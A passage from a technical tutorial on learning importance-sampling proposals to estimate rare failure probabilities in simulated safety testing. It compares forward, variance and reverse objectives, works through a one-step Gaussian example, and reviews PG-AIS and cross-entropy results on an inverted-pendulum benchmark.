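The cross-entropy method has the same objective. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes it as minimising the forward divergence over a sequence of increasingly rare failure regions, and states that its estimates become less stable when there are several separate regions. Names for this divergence vary between fields. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015) uses it to learn a state-dependent control and calls it "reverse", so it is safer to check which distribution the average is over than to rely on the name.

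### The estimator's own variance

For a single run, the variance of the weighted result is $\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I\,w^2] - \mu^2$. Only the first part depends on $\theta$. Writing it as an integral makes the derivative short:

$$\nabla_\theta \int \frac{I(\tau)\,p(\tau)^2}{q_\theta(\tau)}\,d\tau = -\int \frac{I(\tau)\,p(\tau)^2}{q_\theta(\tau)^2}\,\nabla_\theta q_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[I(\tau)\,w(\tau)^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

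This is the forward gradient with $w$ squared and without the factor $1/\mu$. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) derived it in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* to train a behaviour policy, a second policy that collects data for estimating the average reward of a given policy. In their version, the run's total reward replaces $I$.

In a 4-by-4 grid world, evaluating a partly trained policy with 100 runs from the learned behaviour policy gave a mean squared error 85% lower than using 100 runs from the policy itself. The reduction was 31% for a fully trained policy, whose rewards varied less. In another test, which varied the probability of an action worth 50 points, the method removed a larger share of the variance when the action was rarer. This is encouraging for failure estimation, but training starts from the policy under evaluation, which gives almost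 no signal when failures are very rare.

Squaring the weights also makes training noisier. If two failing runs in a batch have weights that differ by a factor of 100, their influence on the variance gradient differs by a factor of 10,000, so one run can easily determine the whole update. Hanna and colleagues found that large step sizes made training diverge, and that a bad step can raise the variance of the next gradient estimate. This is a fair argument for training on the forward divergence even when the tester's goal is to reduce variance.

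### The sign trap

Most reinforcement-learning software contains a policy-gradient routine that takes a reward for each run and raises the average reward. Passing this routine a reward of $-I\,w^2$ trains the policy in exactly the wrong direction, even though the aim is to minimise $I\,w^2$.

The routine treats the reward as a fixed number, but $w = p/q_\theta$ changes with $\theta$. Since $\nabla_\theta w = -w\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta$, the squared weight has gradient $-2w^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta$. The two calculations, side by side, are:

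| Step | Weight treated as fixed | Weight differentiated too |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how often runs occur | $+\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I w^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta]$ | $+\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I w^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta]$ |
| Change in the weight itself | omitted | $-2\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I w^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta]$ |
| Resulting gradient of $\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I w^2]$ | $+\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I w^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta]$ | $-\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I w^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta]$ |

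The omitted term is twice as large as the remaining one and has the opposite sign. A routine that treats the reward $-I\,w^2$ as fixed therefore makes every failing run less likely. Failures soon stop appearing, and the gradient estimates and the measured variance of the batch both drop to zero, so training can look as if it has converged perfectly.

The remedy is to pass $+I\,w^2$ as the reward, even though it is the quantity to be minimised, because making a failing run more likely raises $q_\theta$ and so lowers that run's weight. Hanna and colleagues interpret their method as REINFORCE with the squared weighted return as its reward. If a programmer instead writes the batch average of $I\,w^2$ as a loss and lets automatic differentiation work through $w$ with the sampled runs held fixed, the result is $-2\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I w^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta]$. This is twice the true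 gradient, which is harmless.

### Reverse divergence

Swapping the distributions gives $D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,q^*)$, an average over the proposal's own runs. As it stands it is useless for training: $q^*$ gives safe runs zero probability, so the divergence is infinite whenever the proposal can produce a safe run. The usual way out is a softer target that multiplies the probability of each failing run by $e^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a finite bonus:

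$$q_\lambda(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,e^{\lambda I(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1 + \mu(e^\lambda - 1).$$

The divergence and its gradient are then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,q_\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{q_\theta(\tau)}{p(\tau)} - \lambda I(\tau)\right] + \log Z,$$

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,q_\lambda) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\big(\lambda I(\tau) + \log w(\tau)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

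The quantity inside the average again depends on $\theta$, but this does not change the gradient. The extra term is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. A standard policy-gradient routine can therefore treat $\lambda I + \log w$ as a fixed reward.

That reward is a failure bonus, plus $\log p$, which favours likely disturbances, minus $\log q_\theta$, which rewards the policy for staying random. Reinforcement learning with this last term is called "maximum-entropy". Basic adaptive stress testing has the bonus and the likelihood term but not the randomness term. With a large enough bonus, in a simulator where the disturbances determine the outcome, its best policy always plays the single most likely failing sequence, which makes it a very bad proposal for estimating $\mu$.

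*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that, for rewards with a divergence penalty, the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. With a bonus of $\lambda$, that optimum is $q_\lambda$, under which a share $\mu e^\lambda/Z$ of runs fail. Half of them fail when $\lambda$ is about $\log(1/\mu)$, or 10.8 for the pendulum. All failing runs then have the same weight, and the relative variance of a single run is about 1. Raising the bonus to 15.4 makes 99% of runs fail. A tester needs a rough idea of $\mu$ to set $\lambda$, which neither of the other objectives requires.

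### A one-step example

Let the disturbance be one number $x$ from a standard normal distribution, and let failure mean $x > 4$. The proposal is a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, so $\theta$ is the only parameter to learn. Let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density and $\bar\Phi(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The failure probability is $\mu = \bar\Phi(4) \approx 3.17\times10^{-5}$.

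For the forward objective, the score of one sample is $x - \theta$, so the gradient is zero when $\theta$ equals the average of $x$ over real failures:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x > 4] = \frac{\varphi(4)}{\bar\Phi(4)} = \frac{1.338\times10^{-4}}{3.167\times10^{-5}} \approx 4.23.$$

For the variance, the weight is $w(x) = e^{-\theta x + \theta^2/2}$, and completing the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I\,w^2] = \int_4^\infty \varphi(x)\,e^{-\theta x + \theta^2/2}\,dx = e^{\theta^2}\,\bar\Phi(4+\theta).$$

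Setting the derivative of the integral's logarithm to zero gives $2\theta = \varphi(4+\theta)/\bar\Phi(4+\theta)$. At $\theta = 4.12$ both sides are 8.24. Dividing the integral by $\mu^2$ and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of a single run for any $\theta$.

| Mean $\theta$ | How chosen | Share of runs that fail | Relative variance | Runs for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nominal distribution | 0.003% | 31,573 | 3.16 million |
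| 4.00 | at the threshold | 50% | 4.51 | 451 |
| 4.12 | lowest variance | 55% | 4.47 | 447 |
| 4.23 | lowest forward divergence | 59% | 4.50 | 450 |
| 4.97 | lowest reverse divergence, $\lambda = 20$ | 83% | 6.9 | 690 |
| 5.95 | lowest reverse divergence, $\lambda = 100$ | 97% | 29 | 2,880 |

The forward and variance objectives are practically interchangeable here. Even the crude choice of centring the proposal's mean on the threshold performs almost as well. Aolaritei, Van Parys and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling*, arrive at that choice by minimising an upper bound on the same variance.

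The bottom rows of the table show why a proposal's failure rate is a poor measure of its quality. A large bonus penalises safe runs so heavily that the proposal moves deep into the failure region. It then rarely samples values just above 4, where most real failures lie, and the few it does sample there carry very large weights.

The starting point matters for the reverse objective as well. With $\lambda = 20$, it has a second, shallower minimum at $\theta \approx 0.003$. Descent from the nominal distribution stops there, because a small shift lowers the likelihood and adds almost no failures. Descent reaches 4.97 only if it starts above about 2.5. The exact forward gradient points towards 4.23 from any starting point, but a sampled estimate of it is zero until a failure is sampled.

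This example also makes a simple unit test for the sign error. Starting from $\theta = 0$, correct code raises the mean, while code with the sign reversed lowers it. By $\theta = -1$, only one in 3.5 million runs sampled from the proposal fails, and the relative variance is 3.7 million.

### Where coverage breaks down

The forward objective favours covering all failures, but small changes to the example show the limits of this preference. Suppose first that training can also change the proposal's width. The forward divergence is then lowest when the proposal matches the mean and spread of real failures, which gives a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Despite this match, the importance-sampling variance is infinite, as it is for any standard deviation below about 0.71, because the proposal's upper tail falls off faster than the square of the nominal density. The problem would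 be hard to notice in practice, since most estimates would be close to the truth and a rare one would be far too high.

Thin tails barely affect the forward divergence, which averages the logarithm of a ratio, but they affect the variance much more because it averages the ratio itself. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) first search for coverage of the failure region, then fit a mixture of normal distributions under a constraint that keeps the variance finite. They note that finite variance does not guarantee stable estimates from a fixed number of runs. For a policy network that outputs a mean and a width, the simplest precaution is to keep the width from falling below the nominal width.

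Now fix the width at 1 again and let failure mean $x > 4$ or $x < -4$, like a rod that can fall either way. By symmetry, the forward and variance objectives both return $\theta = 0$, which is the nominal distribution, so the learned proposal is no improvement. If the width can change, the forward objective spreads the proposal to a standard deviation of about 4.2 around zero, with a relative variance of 17.5. The reverse objective with $\lambda = 20$ and a fixed width moves the proposal to $+4.97$ or $-4.97$ and leaves the other side uncovered. It settles on one mode because it is combined with a single-peaked proposal; its unrestricted optimum $q_\lambda$ contains both sides in the right proportions.

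Sampling can cause the same problem under the forward objective. The formula averages over all failures, but the tester estimates it from the proposal's own runs. With the mean at 4.12 and the width at 1, a failure below $-4$ appears about once in $4\times10^{15}$ draws, so in practice no batch will contain one and no sample will move the proposal toward that region. The estimate of $\mu$ is then half the true value, with a small measured error, while the true relative variance is about $3\times10^{15}$.

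Corso and colleagues saw this on the pendulum with continuous torques. When they trained a single normal proposal on the forward divergence, their estimates were 51% too low on average over ten trials, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. Missing one of two equal modes would produce this result. So the forward objective is a good default only if the early proposals reach every failure mode.

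### The same problem in control theory

Physicists and control theorists also arrived at these objectives by studying diffusions, which are systems that drift and receive a small random kick at every instant. They add a steering force $u$ to bring about a rare event, such as a chemical reaction. Shifting the average of a normally distributed kick by $u$ standard deviations adds $u^2/2$ to the divergence between steered and unsteered runs.

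Hartmann, Kebiri and colleagues (2019), in *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression*, start from an inequality that holds for any cost $W(\tau)$ and any proposal $q$:

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-W(\tau)}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[W(\tau)] + D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The two sides are equal when $q$ is proportional to $p\,e^{-W}$. With $W = -\lambda I$, the right side is the reverse objective apart from the constant $\log Z$, so minimising it is the optimal control problem of causing failures with as little force as possible. If $W$ is zero for failures and infinite for safe runs, the inequality implies that any proposal that always fails has a divergence from $p$ of at least $\log(1/\mu)$. For the pendulum, the least total effort that topples the rod every time is therefore 10.8.

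The best force pushes the system in the direction where the logarithm of the failure probability rises fastest. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this force for transitions between two regions. The steered process has exactly the distribution of the original process conditioned on the event, so it is the continuous-time form of the ideal policy $q^*(x \mid s)$. The force changes only the drift, not the size of the random kicks. This explains why a policy that only shifts the average disturbance can do very well when time steps are short, although a single shifted normal could not get below a relative variance of 4.47 in the one-step example.

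Nüsken and Richter (2020), in *Solving high-dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs using neural networks*, prove that for diffusions with suitable costs, the control with the lowest cost also reproduces the conditioned distribution and gives an estimate with zero variance. The objectives still behave differently during training. They compared how noisy the loss estimates are in high dimensions and close to the solution, and among the losses they considered only one, the log-variance, was stable in both respects. For the softened target it is

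$$L_r(\theta) = \operatorname{Var}_r\!\left[\log\frac{q_\theta(\tau)}{p(\tau)} - \lambda I(\tau)\right],$$

where $r$ is any distribution that can produce all the relevant runs. Its stability has a simple explanation. The loss contains a sum of log-ratios over time steps, while the forward and variance gradients contain their product, which varies far more in long runs. And at the solution the bracket is the same for every run, so the sampled gradient vanishes, whereas a sampled forward gradient still averages $\mu\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta$ and keeps jittering around zero. If $r$ is the current proposal, held fixed while differentiating, the gradient of $L_r$ is twice the reverse gradient, so it can inherit the habit of settling on one mode. Drawing runs from a broader $r$ is the natural defence.

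Quer and Ribera Borrell (2023), in *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning*, cite a result that the relative error of the estimate grows exponentially with the control's error relative to the optimum. Du and colleagues try to reduce the control's error by learning the logarithm of the event probability directly, from short runs that need not reach the event and may come from another sampling process. They prove that any point where their loss has zero gradient is the true solution, and they applied the method to molecular systems as large as a small protein folding in water. The proof assumes the learned function can take any form, so a particular neural network can still get stuck at a wrong solution.

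### What theory guarantees about training

Convexity explains why the one-step example had a single minimum under the forward and variance objectives. The part of the variance that depends on $\theta$ is also the average of $I\,w$ under $p$. If $\log w$ is a convex function of $\theta$ for every run, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, then $w$ and this average are convex too, and every local minimum is a global one. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that this condition holds for several common families, including shifted normals and mixtures with adjustable shares. The same condition makes the forward divergence convex, since $\log w$ equals $-\log q_\theta$ plus a term without $\theta$. It does not make the reverse divergence convex, as the two minima in the example showed.

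Aolaritei and colleagues also prove that a gradient method that tunes a proposal while solving a separate optimisation problem converges to the best proposal in the family. In the limit, the method is as accurate as if the tester had known that proposal from the start. Their assumptions include a bounded parameter range and a unique, well-behaved optimum. A neural-network policy generally fails the convexity condition, so the relevant guarantee is the one from Hanna and colleagues, which says that training with suitable step sizes reaches a local minimum of the variance.

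Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, extend the theory to policies with several time steps. They show that the variance is convex, and so has no bad local minima, when the policy is linear-softmax, which means that it scores each action with a weighted sum of state features and converts the scores to probabilities. Projected gradient descent then approaches the global optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ updates. The constant in this bound contains $C^{2T}T^3$, where $C$ is the largest ratio $p(x \mid s)/q_\theta(x \mid s)$ at any step. For a run of $T = 20$ steps with $C = 2$, this factor is about $9\times10^{15}$. The bound would then become useful only after more than $10^{31}$ updates, so it doesn't help in deciding how long to train.

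*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids a long search by building on a policy that is optimal for one step, assuming all later steps follow the original policy. It proves that the resulting estimates have lower variance. For failure testing with deterministic transitions, the rule is to sample $x$ in proportion to $p(x \mid s)\sqrt{v(s'_x)}$, whereas the ideal policy uses $v(s'_x)$ without the square root. In the three-push example from the previous section, applying this rule at every step gives the first push a probability of 0.33 instead of the ideal 0.68. The relative variance is 1.08, barely better than the 1.10 of the best fixed push probability. The rule also still requires an estimate of $v$, which is hard to obtain when failures are rare.

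Chen and colleagues mainly study what happens when the dynamics change after training. They train the sampling policy against an adversary that alters the transition probabilities to make the variance as large as possible. They then test each method against its own adversary of this kind, on randomly generated decision problems and an inventory task. The new method's variance rose least, while the variance of two earlier methods, including that of Hanna and colleagues, rose more than that of plain Monte Carlo. Their convergence theorem assumes that the adversary gets close to the worst case, but they prove only that its gradient goes to zero. The theorem also does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments. The tasks were small, and none involved failures as rare as those in safety testing.

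The finding still matters when a tester reuses a proposal, either by training it on a fast simulator and drawing the final runs from a more detailed one, or by keeping it after the controller is updated. The weights remain correct because the transition probabilities still cancel, but the variance may rise. A proposal that concentrates on the old controller's weaknesses may rarely sample the new controller's, so it needs retraining after a substantial change.

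## Running the training loop

The algorithm of Corso and colleagues is called policy gradient adaptive importance sampling, or PG-AIS. It lowers the forward divergence by gradient steps, which cannot begin until a batch contains a failure. PG-AIS gets round this by temporarily relaxing the definition of failure, then tightening it as the proposal improves. The loop runs as follows:

1. Pre-train the proposal network until $q_\theta(x \mid s)$ is close to the nominal $p(x \mid s)$.
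2. Simulate 200 runs with the current proposal.
3. Sort the runs by failure score and set a provisional threshold $\gamma_k$ that a fixed share $\rho$ of them reach, but never set it above the real threshold $\gamma$.
4. Compute each run's importance weight, and store its weight and score for the final estimate.
5. Take a gradient step that makes the runs above $\gamma_k$ more likely, each in proportion to its weight.
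6. Go back to step 2 until the store holds 50,000 runs, then estimate $\mu$ from all of them using the real $\gamma$.

At 200 runs per pass, the proposal gets 250 updates.

Pre-training keeps a handful of runs with large importance weights from dominating the early updates. If an untrained network shifted every torque by one nominal standard deviation, the logarithm of the weight would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 over 20 steps. Two runs that far apart would differ in weight by a factor of nearly 90. Corso and colleagues pre-train for 100 passes over 10,000 data points, so that training begins with all weights near 1.

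Storing every run saves simulations, but a typical estimate comes out too low. Runs stored before the proposal makes real failures common almost never fail, so the estimate falls short by roughly their share of all runs. If they made up 25 of the 250 batches, the shortfall would be about 10%. The estimate is still right on average, because an early run occasionally does fail. With a weight near 1, such a run adds $1/50{,}000 = 2\times10^{-5}$ to the estimate, which is as much as the entire failure probability being estimated.

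### Where the rising threshold comes from

PG-AIS takes its threshold from the cross-entropy method, which tunes a proposal in rounds. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces the method to an adaptive algorithm that Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997, which tuned a proposal by minimising variance. Rubinstein soon replaced the variance with the forward divergence, which made the method much easier to use because the best parameters then have an explicit formula for many common distributions.

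Each round draws samples from the current proposal, sets a threshold at the score that the top fraction $\rho$ of them reach, and fits a new proposal to those top samples, weighted by $p/q$. The new proposal produces higher scores, so the next round's threshold is higher. In the tutorial's example, five roads of random length connect two towns, and the task is to estimate the probability that the shortest route is longer than 2. With 1,000 samples per round and $\rho = 0.1$, the thresholds were 0.575, 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. A further 100,000 samples from the last proposal gave an estimate of $1.34\times10^{-5}$ with a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed $10^8$ samples for the same precision.

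We can compute the thresholds exactly for the previous section's one-step example, which has a standard normal disturbance and failure at $x > 4$. We set $\rho = 0.1$ and fix the proposal's width at 1. Under the nominal distribution, one sample in ten exceeds 1.28, and fitting to those samples moves the proposal's mean to 1.76. One in ten samples from this new proposal exceeds 3.04, which moves the mean to 3.32. The next threshold would be 4.60, but the rule caps it at 4, so the mean becomes 4.23, the forward optimum found earlier. This takes three rounds, even though a nominal sample exceeds 4 only once in about 31,600 draws.

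When a system has few states, the fitting step only requires counting. A formula quoted by Ridder sets the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to the fraction of visits to $s$ in failing runs that are followed by a move to $s'$. In the three-push example, this gives the ideal first-push probability of 0.679. A policy network replaces the table of counts and can generalise to states that no run has visited exactly.

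Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, say that $\rho$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. They add that, under certain technical conditions, an idealised version with exact averages is guaranteed to reach $\gamma$ if $\rho$ is small enough. Corso and colleagues do not report their value of $\rho$. With 200 runs, the usual range leaves 2 to 20 runs to learn from.

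The sorting step needs a graded score, since no threshold can pick out the more dangerous runs in a batch of zeros.

Thresholds can also stall partway. The previous section recommended keeping the proposal's width above a floor to prevent infinite variance, but Lorek and colleagues found that a fixed floor can cause stalling by preventing the proposal from concentrating enough on the dangerous region. They lower the floor when progress stops, raise it again when progress resumes, and restore it fully for the final fit. During the search phase, they also fit the top samples without importance weights, which they apply in a later stage that starts from good coverage.

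Delecki and colleagues do not use the rising threshold. Instead, every run counts to some degree, given by a smooth S-shaped curve in $f(\tau) - \gamma$. A run exactly at the threshold counts as one half. With their setting, a run that falls short by 0.1 counts as about 0.00005, which is still enough to rank one safe run above another.

### Why the rule needs "min"

Corso and colleagues print the threshold rule in two forms. Their description of the cross-entropy method uses

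$$\gamma_k = \max(\gamma,\; f_{\rho N}),$$

where $f_{\rho N}$ is the score at position $\rho N$ in the sorted batch, while the pseudocode for PG-AIS has "min" in place of "max". When failure means exceeding $\gamma$, only "min" works.

Early in training, the top runs score well below $\gamma$. "Max" then returns $\gamma$, so no run counts and the gradient is zero, which is the problem the rule is meant to solve. Late in training, "max" can set the threshold too high. Suppose the proposal in the one-step example has reached a mean of 4.5, and $\rho = 0.2$. The top fifth of its samples lie above about 5.3, so "max" raises the threshold to 5.3 and more than 99.8% of real failures no longer count. With "min" the threshold stays at 4. De Boer and colleagues and Kroese and colleagues both describe the same cap in words, resetting the threshold to $\gamma$ whenever it would go higher.

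The sort order is also a problem. Corso and colleagues write that they sort the runs in ascending order, but this puts position $\rho N$ near the bottom of the batch. Taken literally, with $\rho = 0.2$, this would let about 80% of runs count as failures. In the one-step example, the mean would settle at about 0.73 and never get near 4. The rule needs either a descending sort or position $(1-\rho)N$. Both errors are probably slips in the write-up, since the published results would be hard to get with either in the code, but anyone working from the paper will need to correct them.

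Taking the maximum is right when low scores mean danger. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) scores a drive by its shortest time to collision, so the threshold has to come down towards $\gamma$. The paper's text correctly requires $\gamma_k \ge \gamma$, but its pseudocode takes the minimum. Printing $\gamma_k$ after the first batch is a quick way to check any implementation. If $\gamma_k$ already equals $\gamma$ but no run has failed, the rule is reversed.

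### One update by hand

Continue with the one-step example, where $f(x) = x$ and $\gamma = 4$. Suppose the proposal's mean has reached $\theta = 1$, and a batch of ten runs gives

$$-0.4,\; 0.1,\; 0.5,\; 0.8,\; 1.0,\; 1.2,\; 1.5,\; 1.9,\; 2.2,\; 2.8.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, two runs should count. The second-highest score is 2.2, so $\gamma_k = \min(4, 2.2) = 2.2$, and we count runs that score at least 2.2. Their weights are $w(x) = e^{-\theta x + \theta^2/2} = e^{0.5 - x}$, and the derivative of $\log q_\theta(x)$ with respect to $\theta$ is $x - \theta$.

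| $x$ | Weight $w$ | $x - \theta$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.183 | 1.2 | 0.219 |
| 2.8 | 0.100 | 1.8 | 0.181 |

The products add up to 0.400, and averaging over all ten runs gives 0.040. The result is positive, so raising the mean lowers the forward divergence, and the update raises it. The more extreme run has a smaller weight because it is rarer under $p$, so the most extreme disturbance in the batch doesn't dominate the update.

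The cross-entropy method would jump straight to the weighted average of the two runs:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.183\times2.2 + 0.100\times2.8}{0.183 + 0.100} \approx 2.41.$$

PG-AIS can take only a small step in the same direction, because a network has far too many parameters to refit from a few runs. De Boer and colleagues advise using more samples than there are parameters to estimate. The pendulum network has roughly 1,300 parameters and each batch contains 200 runs, so learning has to accumulate over many batches.

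In a pendulum run, all 20 disturbances receive the same weight, whether or not they contributed to the fall.

### Network and optimiser settings

Corso and colleagues use a proposal network with two hidden layers of 32 units and ReLU activations, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. The general training batch size is 1,024, but the policy update in PG-AIS uses all the samples in the batch at once, or 4,000 pairs of states and disturbances for 200 runs of 20 steps. The learning rate is $3\times10^{-4}$, and the gradient is clipped to 1.0 so that one heavily weighted run cannot destabilize training.

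The optimiser is Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning because the gradient shrinks with the average weight over all runs, taking the weight of uncounted runs as zero. That average estimates the nominal probability of exceeding $\gamma_k$, so it falls from about $\rho$ at the start to $2\times10^{-5}$ at the end. Plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate would almost stop changing the parameters just as real failures appeared, while Adam keeps taking steps of a similar size.

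Implementations of Adam usually add a constant of about $10^{-8}$ to the number they divide by. At $\mu = 10^{-9}$ the gradients would be smaller than this constant, so Adam would not fully correct for their small scale. Dividing the weights in each batch by their sum, for training only, would avoid the problem, since rescaling the gradient doesn't change its direction.

In their highway tests, O'Kelly and colleagues computed the final estimate using the proposal from the round with the most dangerous top runs. This consistently did better than using the proposal from the last round.

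### Training several proposals at once

With continuous torques, the policy in PG-AIS outputs a normal distribution, which has a single peak, and the pendulum has two ways to fall. Corso and colleagues therefore train $M$ proposals side by side and draw a fixed number of runs from each. This is multiple importance sampling. A run's weight compares $p$ with the mixture of all $M$ proposals, regardless of which one produced the run:

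$$w(\tau) = \frac{\prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t} q^{(m)}(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The product over time steps comes inside the sum over proposals, because each run follows one proposal from start to finish. Averaging the proposals at every step and then multiplying would give the wrong weights, since that describes a sampler that switches proposals in the middle of a run.

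In the one-step example with failure on both sides, $x > 4$ or $x < -4$, we can use one proposal centred on $+4.12$ and another on $-4.12$. If each run's weight used only its own proposal, the right-hand runs would measure the right-hand failures and the left-hand runs the left-hand ones, so averaging the two groups would typically give half the true probability, even though the proposals together cover both failure regions. The missing half would come from extremely rare samples that land in the failure region on the other side. A sample at $-4.2$ from the right-hand proposal would have a weight of about $1.6\times10^{11}$, compared with 0.0003 under the mixture. Mixture weights reduce the relative variance of a single run from around $10^{15}$ to 4.47, the same as for the one-sided problem.

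This gain is an extreme case of a general theorem stated in *Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* (2015), that mixture weights never give a higher variance than weighting each sample by its own proposal. According to *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025), the lowest variance comes from combining mixture weights with a fixed number of runs from each proposal, instead of picking a proposal at random for each run. If the proposals receive unequal numbers of runs, *Layered Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2015) replaces $1/M$ with each proposal's share of the runs. The tester must evaluate every run under all $M$ networks, but this takes little computation compared with a driving simulation.

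Training must also decide which proposal learns from which run. PG-AIS assigns each run to the proposal under which it is most likely, then updates each proposal only on its own runs. Say one network happens to push left slightly more often than the other. Left falls are likelier under that network, so it receives them, learns from them and pushes left more often still, while the right falls go to the other network. By the end, each proposal on the continuous pendulum had specialised in one direction. The researchers also tried splitting each run's influence between proposals, which made little difference and took more computing. (Their other algorithm, which learns a value function, did not specialise in this way.)

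### Results on the pendulum

Corso and colleagues tested PG-AIS on two versions of the pendulum, one with five possible torques and a failure probability of $2.53\times10^{-5}$, and one with continuous torques and a probability of $1.96\times10^{-5}$. They gave each method ten trials of 50,000 runs. For comparison, they used the cross-entropy method to train a proposal that ignores the state, using the same samples as PG-AIS. The table gives the mean absolute relative error, with the standard deviation across trials.

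| Method | Proposals | Five torques | Continuous torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | – | 0.99 ± 0.49 | 1.03 ± 0.68 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy | 2 | 0.62 ± 0.37 | 0.25 ± 0.21 |
| Cross-entropy | 4 | 0.52 ± 0.24 | 0.34 ± 0.32 |
| PG-AIS | 1 | 0.22 ± 0.22 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| PG-AIS | 2 | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| PG-AIS | 4 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.14 ± 0.23 |

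With two or more proposals, PG-AIS cut the error to between a fifth and a tenth of Monte Carlo's. This slightly overstates the improvement, because Monte Carlo's errors happened to be larger than expected. With about one expected fall per trial, its average error should be about 0.75 for continuous torques and 0.71 for five torques. The improvement is still large compared with those figures.

Using the state clearly helped with five torques, where PG-AIS beat the cross-entropy method at every number of proposals. With continuous torques and a single proposal, it made no difference, and both methods gave about half the reference value. PG-AIS corrected this underestimate with two proposals. The change in its estimate from two to four proposals is within the noise, because with ten trials each mean is uncertain by about a third of the standard deviation beside it.

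This experiment cannot accurately measure the smallest errors in the table, because the reference rates are about as uncertain. Each reference rate comes from 5 million Monte Carlo runs, which leaves an uncertainty of about 10% for continuous torques and 9% for five torques. The signed errors suggest that this uncertainty affects the results. For five torques, PG-AIS with four proposals had an average signed error of $+0.11$, equal to its average absolute error, so essentially every trial came out above the reference. The same is true with two proposals, at $+0.18$. The estimates may have been too high, but a reference rate that is slightly too low would explain at least part of the pattern. Estimating the true rate to within 1% would take about $5\times10^8$ runs, which is feasible for a simulator this simple.

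Delecki and colleagues reran PG-AIS on the continuous pendulum, counting a fall when the rod passed 45 degrees from vertical. They measured an error of 0.47 ± 0.16, again with 50,000 runs and ten trials. Their reference rate, from $10^7$ runs, was also $1.96\times10^{-5}$. The error is close to the original 0.51 for one proposal and far from the 0.10 for two, so the rerun does not confirm the lower error.

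Their own method reached 0.06 ± 0.03 with a single state-dependent normal policy. One such policy can therefore cover both directions by pushing the rod whichever way it already leans, so the single proposal in PG-AIS must have missed one direction because of how it was trained. A plausible cause is the small number of runs used for each update. If the rod happens to fall left in most of them, the update shifts the proposal toward left falls, and the next runs produce even more of them. With extra proposals, one can still sample falls to the right.

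### Pre-training and defensive mixtures

Corso and colleagues also separately tested two of their design choices, pre-training and a defensive mixture. A defensive mixture includes the nominal distribution $p$ among the proposals. If $p$ is one of $K$ equally used distributions, the mixture is at least $p/K$ everywhere, so no weight can exceed $K$. The standard version in this table is pre-trained and has no defensive mixture.

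| Torques | Learned proposals | Standard | Without pre-training | With defensive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Five | 2 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Five | 4 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Continuous | 1 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Continuous | 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Continuous | 4 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Pre-training lowered the error in four of the six cases and raised it slightly in the other two. The researchers recommend it, except perhaps where failures are so hard to find that the rising threshold is not enough. In those cases, a more erratic starting policy might explore better.

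The defensive mixture raised the error in three cases and changed it by no more than 0.01 in the rest. The paper's appendix explains that the nominal runs never produced a failure and that the learned proposals stayed close enough to $p$ that their weights didn't need limiting. With one learned proposal and equal shares, half of the runs would be nominal ones, which almost never fail. According to one sentence in the appendix, the mixture improved performance, but that contradicts the table, the main text and the reasons that follow it, so the sentence is probably missing a "not".

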